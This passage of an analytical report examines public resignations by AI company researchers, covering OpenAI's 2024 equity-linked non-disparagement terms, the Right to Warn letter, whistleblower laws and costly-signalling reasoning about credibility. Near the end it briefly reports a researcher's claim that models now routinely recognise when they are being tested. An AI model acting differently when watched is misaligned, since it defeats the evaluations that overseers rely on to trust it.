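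News reports can also make the protest look larger than it was. In February 2026 Tech Brew counted at least four senior people who had been "loud quitting", but two of them were co-founders of Musk's company xAI whose farewells sounded friendly, and Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. CNN's coverage of the same week included Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI safety executive who had opposed a plan for sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI had fired her over an alleged act of discrimination, which she denied, and said the dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Exit in Hirschman's sense is a choice, so dismissals should be counted separately, even when they follow a dispute about safety.

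Any list of famous cases is strongly biased. It includes people who were senior, wrote memorably or made an alarming claim, and who were willing to take the consequences. Readers can use such a list to learn what protest resignations look like and which arguments the protesters make, but not to estimate what share of worried researchers leave or what share of leavers are worried, because it omits those who stayed and those who left quietly.

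Public resignations became more frequent between 2023 and 2026, but the companies also grew enormously. Robinson wrote that after only three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI. A larger workforce produces more public resignations even if the proportion who object stays the same, and changes to exit agreements made it easier for people who left to speak. The increase alone therefore does not show that alarm grew, though it is compatible with that.

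The bias matters most for Hirschman's fear that an organisation loses its most alert members. A company loses a careful researcher's judgement whether or not the researcher writes an essay about leaving, so the famous cases understate that loss, perhaps by a large factor. They account for nearly all the public pressure, since researchers who leave silently add almost nothing to it.

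## What a public resignation costs the person who resigns

Staff at frontier AI companies receive much of their pay in shares. The employer decides when staff own those shares and often when they can sell them. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used the shares to keep former staff from criticising it, so a researcher who publicly criticised the company after resigning could lose several years' earnings.

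### How shares become money

A new employee is promised shares that vest, or become the employee's own, gradually over several years. Usually none vest until the employee has stayed for a minimum period, called a cliff. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, put the industry standard at twelve months. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025, and in December it reportedly told staff that it would abolish the cliff so that new employees could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested.

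A researcher who resigns before a vesting cliff loses all the shares they have built up. If a researcher is promised $4 million in shares, spread evenly over four years with a six-month cliff, the shares build up at about $83,000 a month. Quitting after four months would leave them with none, while quitting after six would leave them with $500,000. After the cliff, a researcher who resigns keeps the vested shares and gives up only the rest.

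A researcher who resigns still has to sell any vested shares. Google's shares trade on the stock market, but holders of a private company's shares usually have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former staff sell. That can take years. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, told Roytburg (*‘I’m just stuck’*, 2026) that he had about $700,000 in shares he could not sell until some time after the company's stock-market listing. He had just publicly advised his former colleagues to sell theirs if they could, because he thought the frontier companies were overvalued. His criticism was about business, not safety, but anyone who criticises a company while holding its shares stands to lose money if investors take the criticism seriously.

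These rules normally apply regardless of what a departing employee says. A company that wants a promise of silence usually offers extra severance for it, which the employee can turn down. OpenAI instead asked departing employees for the promise in return for letting them keep shares they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit papers

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). A non-disparagement clause barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and a secrecy clause barred them from even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

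Five days later, a second article in Vox showed how OpenAI had pressured departing employees to sign. A letter gave them sixty days to do so if they wanted to keep their vested units, as OpenAI called its shares, but in two cases the papers expired after seven days. When departing employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, company representatives pushed back and warned one of them that not signing could affect their equity. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

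Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, reported a more forgiving view from someone who drafts such contracts for a living. This person thought most of what OpenAI had done was standard practice and that employees who sign without consulting a lawyer have themselves to blame, but objected to the seven-day limit and said three weeks would be more normal.

After one former employee refused the first agreement and took legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat. It sent him new papers saying that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his shares but had no practical way to sell them while the company stayed private. The founding documents of the holding company that managed staff equity gave it complete discretion over who could sell, and let it reduce the vested shares of anyone it dismissed to zero.

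The secrecy clause protected the arrangement by preventing people who had signed from warning colleagues who were thinking of leaving. Those colleagues might first learn of the terms in their last days at the company, with a deadline already running.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. Before Kelsey Piper reported on the agreement in Vox, *simeon_c's Shortform* suggested that AI safety funders compensate him for part of the equity he had given up, so that others would be more willing to refuse. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth.

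His refusal to sign the exit agreement left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI but not to publish its secrets, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He had already written that he had lost confidence in the company, which the exit agreement would have forbidden.

Kokotajlo told the forum that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. One reader asked whether he could have done more good by signing, keeping the money and giving it away. Another replied that nobody who has promised a major AI company not to criticise it should hold a senior post in AI safety, especially in policy, and that Kokotajlo was well suited to such work. On this view, signing would also have harmed him, because nobody could have trusted his judgement of OpenAI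 afterwards.

Others in the discussion wanted to challenge OpenAI's threat to take back vested shares. One commenter thought a court would probably not allow it, and that paying for a lawsuit would help future leavers more than compensating one person would. OpenAI changed its terms before anyone had to test this in court.

### How the terms changed

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this to be a change of policy. On 18 May Altman admitted that the exit papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity. He apologised, and wrote that the company had never used the clause and that he had not known about it.

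The documents in the second Vox article made it harder to believe that Altman had not known about the clauses. In April 2023 he had signed the holding company's founding documents, which contained the powers over departing employees' shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter containing the sixty-day condition, and he told staff that the provision dated from 2019. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, though executives do sometimes sign papers they have not read closely.

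Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May. The next day the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from the old one. It did not release those with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. Sutskever reportedly had one of these, which is another possible explanation for his public silence.

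Mowshowitz thought the change was necessary but not enough. OpenAI had sent a message instead of signing new contracts, so he doubted the promise was legally binding. The message also did not mention tender offers, and he advised former employees to sell their shares as soon as they could. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. That statement covered people who joined a rival but did not clearly cover those who criticised the company.

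Kokotajlo may have lost nothing in the end. Another commenter on the forum wrote that press coverage had pushed OpenAI into giving back his vested units, while the company said it had never taken any away. But when he refused to sign, he believed he was losing most of his family's wealth.

### Coxon's two months

Jacob Coxon would have lost his Anthropic shares even if he had resigned quietly. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at the company for only four months and that staff had to stay for six before any shares vested. If he had stayed two more months, the first of them would have vested. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had already earned his shares and put them at risk by insisting on his right to speak.

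Axios did not put a value on what Coxon gave up. He had also worked at OpenAI and kept his equity there. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which was true, but he still had a stake in OpenAI, which he had also accused of acting irresponsibly. If the slowdown he wanted made AI companies less valuable, his OpenAI shares would probably lose value too.

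Axios contrasted Coxon with people who had left earlier, particularly from Google, after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Hinton also resigned at an age when many people have retired. A public resignation can therefore cost one person a fortune and another very little.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, thirteen people published an open letter asking every advanced AI company to give up this kind of control. In Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories argued that the companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have little duty to share it. Until governments can oversee the companies properly, they wrote, current and former employees are among the few people able to hold them to account. They asked for four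 commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested shares or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation, under an anonymity that staff can verify.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
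4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth demand, which went furthest, was that employees remain free to go to the public until their company had an adequate anonymous process. The signatories accepted that staff should use such a process first once it existed, and that they should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily.

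Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only person to sign by name while working at a frontier company was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously been at Anthropic. Hinton and two other eminent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

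Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for shocking revelations would be disappointed, and suggested that the signatories' own agreements might be one reason the charges seemed so thin. That could be true, but outsiders can't check it.

### What the law protects

The signatories also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal. Lawmakers have since extended protection to some of these dangers, mostly for people who report them to an authority.

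California acted first. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by advisers to the state's governor, named whistleblower protection among the main ways to make the industry more transparent. The state adopted SB 53 that September, and the law's whistleblower rules have applied since January 2026. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not make any contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The law also forbids retaliation. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

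LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out the narrow limits of the protection. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which a court could read as a few members of a safety team or a large share of the company. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. The danger must threaten death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI worries that this bar will discourage people from reporting, because an employee can rarely calculate how many deaths a new kind of risk might cause. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue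 for damages.

SB 53 gives wider protection to reports that a company has broken the law, and any employee can make them. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and avoid materially false statements about those risks. These rules would help in a case like Kokotajlo's complaint about the test of GPT-4 in India. In 2022, skipping a joint safety board's approval broke only a private arrangement. If a large developer now skips a check that it promised in its published plan, an employee can report it to the Attorney General as a violation of the law.

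Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would let a worker whose employer retaliated win back the job and twice the lost pay. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill had gone no further by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

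A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It works through member states' laws, so it is most useful to people who work in those countries, and few of the researchers in this account did. It covers contractors and people who have already left, and gives some protection to relatives. LawAI regrets that SB 53 does not protect relatives too, since couples around San Francisco often both work in AI.

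| | Who has protection | For reporting what | Can they go to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Safety staff for catastrophic dangers, any employee for breaches of the law | Catastrophic dangers above the threshold, breaches of the law | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not passed | Current and former AI workers | Security flaws and safety failures | No, only to Congress, federal authorities or the employer |
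| EU directive with the AI Act, in force | Workers, former workers and contractors | Breaches of EU law | Sometimes, for instance if an authority has not acted or the danger is imminent |

Most of the public resignations since 2023 would fall outside all of these rules. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would cut corners later if the pressure to race continued. He was not reporting an offence, and he addressed his warning to the public. The same applies to Robinson's complaint that OpenAI moves too fast and Adler's fear of the race. The constitutional right to free speech does not protect them either, because it restrains the government, not private contracts. What ex-employees can safely publish depends mainly on what they have signed and whether the company keeps its promise not to enforce it.

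There are good reasons for the law to favour reports to an authority. An official can check a claim and keep it confidential. A researcher who publishes everything might reveal trade secrets or show people how to misuse a model. The Right to Warn signatories accepted much of this. But the argument supports confidentiality agreements and does little to justify a ban on criticism, because a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing secrets. Mowshowitz thought there was a growing case for banning non-disparagement clauses more generally, or at least limiting their scope and length, though he opposed cancelling existing contracts.

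### What happens to careers

A person who resigns publicly may also lose future work. The closest systematic evidence comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker randomly selected thirty cases dating from 1970 or later from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work, and recorded dozens of facts about the person, the organisation and what followed.

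Speaking out clearly harmed the careers of 13 of 30 whistleblowers (43%) and may have harmed those of four more, which would raise the share to 57%. It helped the careers of 17 to 30% and had little or no effect on those of 23 to 40%. Organisations retaliated in 57 to 67% of cases, most often through harassment, followed by unjust dismissal. At least four people received death threats.

These figures do not translate directly into odds for an AI researcher. The lists include famous whistleblowers whose reports had some effect and leave out people whom everyone ignored. Fame could distort the career figures in either direction, because it brings offers of books and campaigning work, but journalists also like stories about people whose employers ruined them. One of the people who gained, Erin Brockovich, received $2.5 million for exposing a Californian gas and electricity company that had never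 employed her. At least 77% of the group spoke up while they still had their jobs, so they were exposed to harassment and dismissal in ways that someone who has resigned is not.

Beri and Baker expect people who resign publicly to lose more in AI than in other fields. Top researchers have unusually lucrative careers to lose, and the field is small enough that a person who angers one company may meet the same people at the next. Most of the thirteen leavers whose statements this report compares found something to do fairly quickly. But only Leike is known to have moved to an established rival, and most of the others went into research, writing, teaching or small organisations. It is hard to tell how many companies would have refused to hire them, since someone who thinks the AI race is reckless is unlikely to apply to another company taking part in it.

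In 1975 Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck published *Resignation in Protest*, the study of high-level government resignations that Hirschman had placed his hopes in. They found that American officials usually left quietly, while British ministers often left over a principle and said so. Time's review compared the Americans to guests at a bad party who are too polite to complain and who send the president thank-you notes. Weisband and Franck thought this politeness helped mistaken policies grow into national disasters. In a passage quoted by The Nation, they blamed a political culture that "fosters conformity rather than conviction".

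Those who left quietly also had practical reasons. JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) concluded from the book that anyone who wants another senior job in Washington had better not resign in protest. A British minister who resigns normally stays in Parliament, with a salary and a place to explain the decision, but an American cabinet member who resigns has no seat in Congress to return to. Clark (2021), however, describes principled resignations during Donald Trump's first term, in which officials often explained their decision in moral terms.

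AI researchers are better placed to resign publicly than the officials of the 1970s were, because more than one employer wants their skills and some foundations pay for independent work on AI safety. It still helps to have another position. When Hinton and Hitzig criticised the industry, he had a university post and she had a Harvard fellowship. A junior researcher with neither, a few months before their first shares vest, would lose far more by making the same criticism.

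## Why a resignation is believed, and what weakens it

Outsiders cannot see what happens inside a frontier AI company, but they can see what someone gave up to leave and criticise it. Economists call such an act a costly signal. People believe it because an insincere person would be unlikely to give up as much.

### Why cost persuades

The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which Spence asked how employers can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. In his simplest example, one kind of worker is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. Education doesn't make either more productive, but each unit costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker half as much. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

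Suppose employers require one and a half units of education. The less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so doesn't get the education. The more productive worker spends only 0.75 for the same raise, so does. Employers find that the rule identifies the more productive workers, and they keep using it. Any requirement between one and two units has this effect, because below one unit both kinds of worker would get the education and above two neither would.

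The education works as a signal only because it is a greater burden for one kind of worker than for the other. Macmillan's *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, part of an economics textbook, gives the general condition that the net benefit of sending the signal must differ between types of sender. Even an expensive act doesn't help an observer tell an honest person from a dishonest one if it would suit both equally well.

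Researchers who forfeit shares by resigning give up the same amount of money whether their alarm is real or pretended, but those who are alarmed have more reason to accept the loss. A researcher who thinks the company might get everyone killed finds it painful to keep working there, and has less use for money that will arrive in a few years if the world may not last that long. A researcher who is pretending gets only attention in return. Outsiders therefore learn less from a resignation when the attention is worth a lot to the person resigning or the money matters little to them.

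### Putting numbers on belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much difference the price makes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a listener gives, before the resignation, that the speaker is sincere, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier a sincere speaker is to resign than an insincere one.

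In an illustrative case, a listener sees a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an insider is sincerely alarmed. If the insider makes a statement that requires no sacrifice and that sincere people are twice as likely to make as insincere people, the odds rise to 2 to 4, or 33%. If the insider instead makes a sacrifice that sincere people are eight times as likely to make, the odds rise to 8 to 4, or 67%.

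| Belief beforehand | After a free statement (ratio 2) | After a sacrifice (ratio 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 14% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% |

The same sacrifice leaves a confirmed sceptic doubtful and an open-minded listener nearly certain, and neither is reasoning badly. The likelihood ratio of eight should cover the whole resignation, including the words. A listener who multiplies the odds by two for the words and then by eight for the resignation counts the words twice.

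A ratio of eight could arise if 8% of sincerely alarmed insiders make such a sacrifice and 1% of the others do. Staying in the job would then be very weak evidence that someone is unworried, because 92% of the alarmed insiders also stay. A listener who sees an insider stay should lower the 20% only to about 19%. Nobody has measured the real ratios, and the example shows only which quantities matter.

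### Being sincere and being right

An insider can be sincere and certain but still wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI without human help. That didn't happen within months, though the failed prediction doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

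A listener who believes the insider is sincere must still judge how great the danger is. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is as great as the insider says, and that insiders are twice as likely to become alarmed if it is that great as if it isn't. If the listener is completely sure the insider is sincere, the 10% rises to 18%. It would not rise further if the insider gave up another million dollars, because the listener already has no doubt about the insider's sincerity. It would rise further only if the listener had reason to think that this insider's alarm is an unusually reliable sign of danger.

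Resignations are believed partly because AI company staff have access to information that outsiders lack. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out that staff at the big companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data on future models months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that the public and government can't yet see. Axios called Coxon a low-level employee who had spent only four months at Anthropic, which limits what he could know about that company. But his three years at the two companies let him see how quickly the models improved over a longer period.

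Expertise makes a resigning researcher more believable only on the subjects it covers. Coxon's work on pretraining equipped him to judge the pace of AI progress, but gave him no special knowledge of whether governments could agree to slow it. Hinton could speak with unusual authority about how neural networks learn, and Hitzig about how advertising affects a company's incentives. Their expertise made them credible on those subjects whether or not they gave up much money by resigning.

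Specific evidence lets outsiders check a claim instead of trusting the person who makes it. Microsoft's confirmation of the unapproved GPT-4 test in India was better evidence that Kokotajlo was reliable about events inside OpenAI than his willingness to risk his shares. It was much weaker evidence for his forecasts, since a person can report past events accurately and still misjudge the future.

Corroboration, meaning public support from people with their own inside knowledge, mattered most in Coxon's case. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the Anthropic safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton echoed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, also agreed. All three still worked at Anthropic, so they had more to lose by agreeing than by keeping quiet.

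These colleagues could confirm Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic believe, which they were in a nearly ideal position to know, but they could not confirm that the belief is true. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes this distinction in discussing Hubinger's estimate of the risk. It notes that personal probabilities about unprecedented events "are not measurements" and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower.

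### Witnesses who know one another

Several warnings should persuade more than one, but how much more depends on whether the insiders formed their views independently. If a listener initially gives the warning a 10% chance of being right and treats each sincere insider's alarm as doubling the odds, three independent insiders would raise that chance to 47%. If all three became alarmed through the same conversations, they count as little more than one witness, and the listener should stay near 18%.

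Researchers at the frontier companies are much closer to the second case. Leike and Saunders were on the same team at OpenAI, and Brundage and Campbell were together on another. Axios described a typical Anthropic employee who watches the models improve all day and then spends "nights and weekends" with similar people, discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. Some researchers also chose safety work because they were already worried, so their alarm cannot be treated as something they learned on the job. Even Hinton, from an older generation and a different company, had supervised Sutskever's doctorate.

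When two friends attend the same meeting and give matching accounts of it, each account still supports the other, because either friend could have misremembered the meeting or refused to back the other up. Their agreement is weaker evidence for a judgement, such as how likely catastrophe is, because one may have persuaded the other.

Repetition by strangers adds even less. Lichtenberg described two mechanisms that make a claim look better supported than it is. In an information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed a belief and sensibly stop weighing their own evidence, so each new endorsement adds no information. In an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. Either can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon reached a far larger audience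 than Sharma or Leike had, but Lichtenberg rightly concluded that this was no reason to think him more credible.

### Marketing and money

Many critics suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, because it implies that the product is very powerful. Axios observed that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see either hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". The suspicion is reasonable about executives, who keep their shares while giving these warnings.

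The charge that such warnings are advertising fits Coxon badly. He kept no stake in Anthropic, and according to The Next Web he said he was leaving the industry. The temporary ban he raised as a possibility would stop the companies from making better models to sell. Axios also found the companies in "full panic" about public hostility that week, and Newport, a sceptic, read the statements from Anthropic's staff as a threat. An advertiser would hardly want either reaction. A sincere warning may still make a company's products sound impressive, but that side effect is not evidence of whether the speaker is honest.

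The charge of self-interest is stronger against a researcher who leaves for a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic within a month of resigning, and his criticism of OpenAI was useful to his new employer. A suspicious listener can discount the criticism for that reason, but his complaint about computing power is harder to dismiss because journalists could check it.

Another objection is that many leavers are already rich. Losing a million dollars hurts someone with twenty million much less than someone with two hundred thousand, whether or not the person is sincere. When the loss hurts less, more people would be willing to resign insincerely, and the likelihood ratio drops towards that of a statement that costs nothing. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Coxon, who left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by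 2030*, was otherwise critical of him but gave him credit for this, because nobody could accuse him of making millions from the company's stock-market listing while telling others not to.

A resignation is a weaker signal when the leaver sacrifices little, but that is no reason to think the leaver is lying. A wealthy leaver has less need of a fee, a job or a former employer's goodwill. Hinton sacrificed little by leaving Google at 75, and people listened to him because of what he knew.

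Dissent can also help a career, so the sacrifice can be smaller than it looks. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, by Jiang, Wan and Zhao, studied how individual board members voted at public companies in China from 2004 to 2012. Directors with more at stake in their careers were more likely to dissent, and the market eventually rewarded dissenters with more seats on other boards. Beri and Baker's whistleblowers fared worse, although speaking out helped some of their careers while hurting more. An AI researcher who resigns publicly may lose some opportunities but gain speaking invitations and a book contract, so a listener should judge the sacrifice by the net result the person could reasonably expect.

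### What Coxon left out

The sharpest criticism of Coxon was that he offered nothing others could check. Forlini complained that he had published no screenshots or emails and described no case of managers ignoring a warning sign. He named no project to shut down and no leader who should resign. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed only public information about their practices.

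Coxon himself made the strongest point for this side when he told Axios that he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic, only pressure that might lead to one. So "neither company is acting responsibly" did not mean that he had seen Anthropic break its own rules.

The admission weakens his charge against Anthropic but raises confidence in his honesty. Someone who wanted to damage the company could have hinted at something worse, and few people could have contradicted him. The admission also clarifies his claim. According to The Next Web's summary, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure around it, but he did not call it fake. Internal evidence such as a leaked email could not settle his other complaint, that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

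Forlini also overstated the case when she wrote that he suggested no new legislation and didn't say what people should do. He had raised the idea of companies agreeing to slow down, and Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* highlighted his remark that stopping a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. These proposals weren't detailed enough to draft a bill from, but they gave the public something to debate.

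Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the gaps, but they cannot explain all of them, since a leaver can often describe a kind of decision, or say how often something happened, without revealing anything a competitor could use. Forlini offered a kinder interpretation, that a warning with few details sets an easier precedent for colleagues who are uneasy but can't prove anything. This could bring more people forward, but it would also make well-founded warnings harder to tell from the rest.

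Coxon's critics are right that his thread was weak evidence of misconduct. It was much stronger evidence of what AI researchers privately fear, especially after his former colleagues agreed with him. It also added one informed person's judgement about the danger itself, but the public already had plenty of those.

### What the resignations of company directors show

People who resign may also deceive themselves. Someone who is exhausted, bored or passed over for promotion can come to believe they are leaving on principle. Costly signalling is poor protection against this, because people who have convinced themselves will make the same sacrifice as people whose account is accurate. A record of earlier complaints is better protection, because a complaint made while the person still hoped to stay cannot be an excuse for going. Kokotajlo, for example, had pressed Altman about safety the year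 before resigning.

The best-measured evidence on mixed motives comes from company boards, because American law creates a record of why directors leave. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Form 8-K*, a listed company must report when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement, known to an executive officer, about its operations, policies or practices. The company must describe the disagreement, file anything the director wrote about it, show the director its account and publish any reply. Until August 2004, according to Gerdes's *Boardroom Brawls*, the duty applied only if the director wrote a letter and asked for publicity. The regulator had proposed the stricter rule in 1978, backed down when companies objected, and revived it after Enron and other corporate scandals.

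Companies almost never report that a director resigned over a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov's *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* examines 3,825 filings about departures of directors and senior executives from S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024. Only four filings, about 0.1%, disclosed a disagreement, and those four covered twelve directors. This share understates how often companies disclose directors' disagreements, because the total includes executives, for whom companies need only report the fact and date of departure. But an earlier study of directors still found a share of only 1.6%.

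Some of the silence hides real disputes. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company announced that he would not stand for re-election and mentioned no disagreement. News reports later described his objections to its heavy spending on virtual worlds. Eckstein and Granov write that directors keep quiet because they fear lawsuits, a reputation as troublemakers, harm to friends on the board and a fall in the value of their own shares. Sutskever resembles these directors, since he wrote a long memo against Altman but left with a warm farewell.

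The reasons directors give for resigning are a poor guide to why they leave. In *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth*, Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that independent directors, who have no other tie to the company, were more likely to resign when weak performance lay ahead and tended to hide this behind harmless reasons that nobody could check. Investors marked the shares down anyway, but by too little. An earlier version, *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, reported that vague or missing reasons were associated with poor results both before and after the resignation.

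Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied unexpected departures without considering the reasons directors gave. They used age, attendance, new appointments and the company's results to estimate each director's chance of staying another year, and counted a departure as a surprise if that chance was above 75%. About 30% of 7,154 departures were surprises. In the following year, companies with a surprise departure were 25.5% more likely than the average company to correct their accounts because of irregularities, and 23.8% more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud. Expected departures did not predict either outcome.

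Losing a good director might itself have caused the trouble. To test this, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at directors who had died, since their departures could not have been a response to coming trouble. Companies did not get worse after those deaths, which suggests that the directors who quit had seen trouble coming. An outsider would hope that an AI researcher's resignation is informative in the same way. The signal was weak, however. Corrections of this kind occur in only 1.57% of company-years, so an increase of a quarter brings the rate to about 2% after a director leaves unexpectedly. The likelihood ratio is roughly one and a quarter, lower than that of the illustrative free statement.

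Investors seem to learn more from a director who criticises the company in public than from one who says they are busy. *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) compared 52 resignation announcements made between 1990 and 2003. Half of the directors said they were busy, and share prices hardly moved. The other half were classed as leaving amid conflict, and share prices fell by 3.1% on average over three days. The companies in the conflict group had weaker boards, falling sales and signs that managers had inflated earnings. The sample is small, and the conflict group includes directors who gave no reason for leaving.

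Dewally and Peck concluded that the directors who criticised their companies spoke out to save their own reputations. These directors were typically in their mid-fifties, with backgrounds in finance and careers still to protect, and many had sat on the committees that oversee accounts or pay. Yet the companies they criticised did have problems, so an AI researcher's wish to avoid blame or look principled is no reason to dismiss the warning. The same motive may explain why the research found problems at those companies, because people who care about their reputations want to leave before a scandal breaks.

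Public criticism may also arrive late. Eckstein and Granov found that the rare open disagreements usually appeared in the company's filings after the press had reported them, so investors learned little from the filings. Robinson and Coxon likewise pointed to breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced, but they added an insider's view of why such breaches happen.

The comparison has limits. Directors can ask to see anything in the company, whereas a researcher may know one team well and the rest by rumour. Accounting failures come to light within a few years, so scholars can compare a director's resignation with what followed. A forecast that AI will kill everyone can't be tested in time to be useful. Listeners can test only the smaller claims that come with it, such as Kokotajlo's about the safety board, and give more credit to people whose claims hold up.

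Outsiders can also ask for more detail. University of Notre Dame's *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* describes similarly uninformative filings from companies that dismiss their auditors. In 2010, when the regulator asked one small company, Blue Wave Group, why it had dismissed its auditor, the company replied with detailed complaints about the auditor's expertise and work ethic. No regulator puts such questions to a researcher who resigns, so journalists have to ask them. In his Axios interview, Coxon made his admission about Anthropic and said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, neither of which he had mentioned in his thread.

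## What leaving does to influence inside the company

A researcher who resigns in public gains an audience outside the company but gives up inside influence, the difference an employee makes to its decisions, research and culture by being there. The company will usually hire a successor, who would supply some of the same work and influence. That part, called the replacement effect, varies a good deal from one part of the job to another.

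### What a successor can supply

Staff at a frontier company can see unreleased models, test results and launch plans. A researcher who resigns loses this access on their last day, and what they remember soon goes out of date because the companies release new models so often. The successor gets the same access, so the company loses little information except the researcher's memory of why it made past choices. Outsiders lose more if the successor is slower to notice a danger or less willing to mention it.

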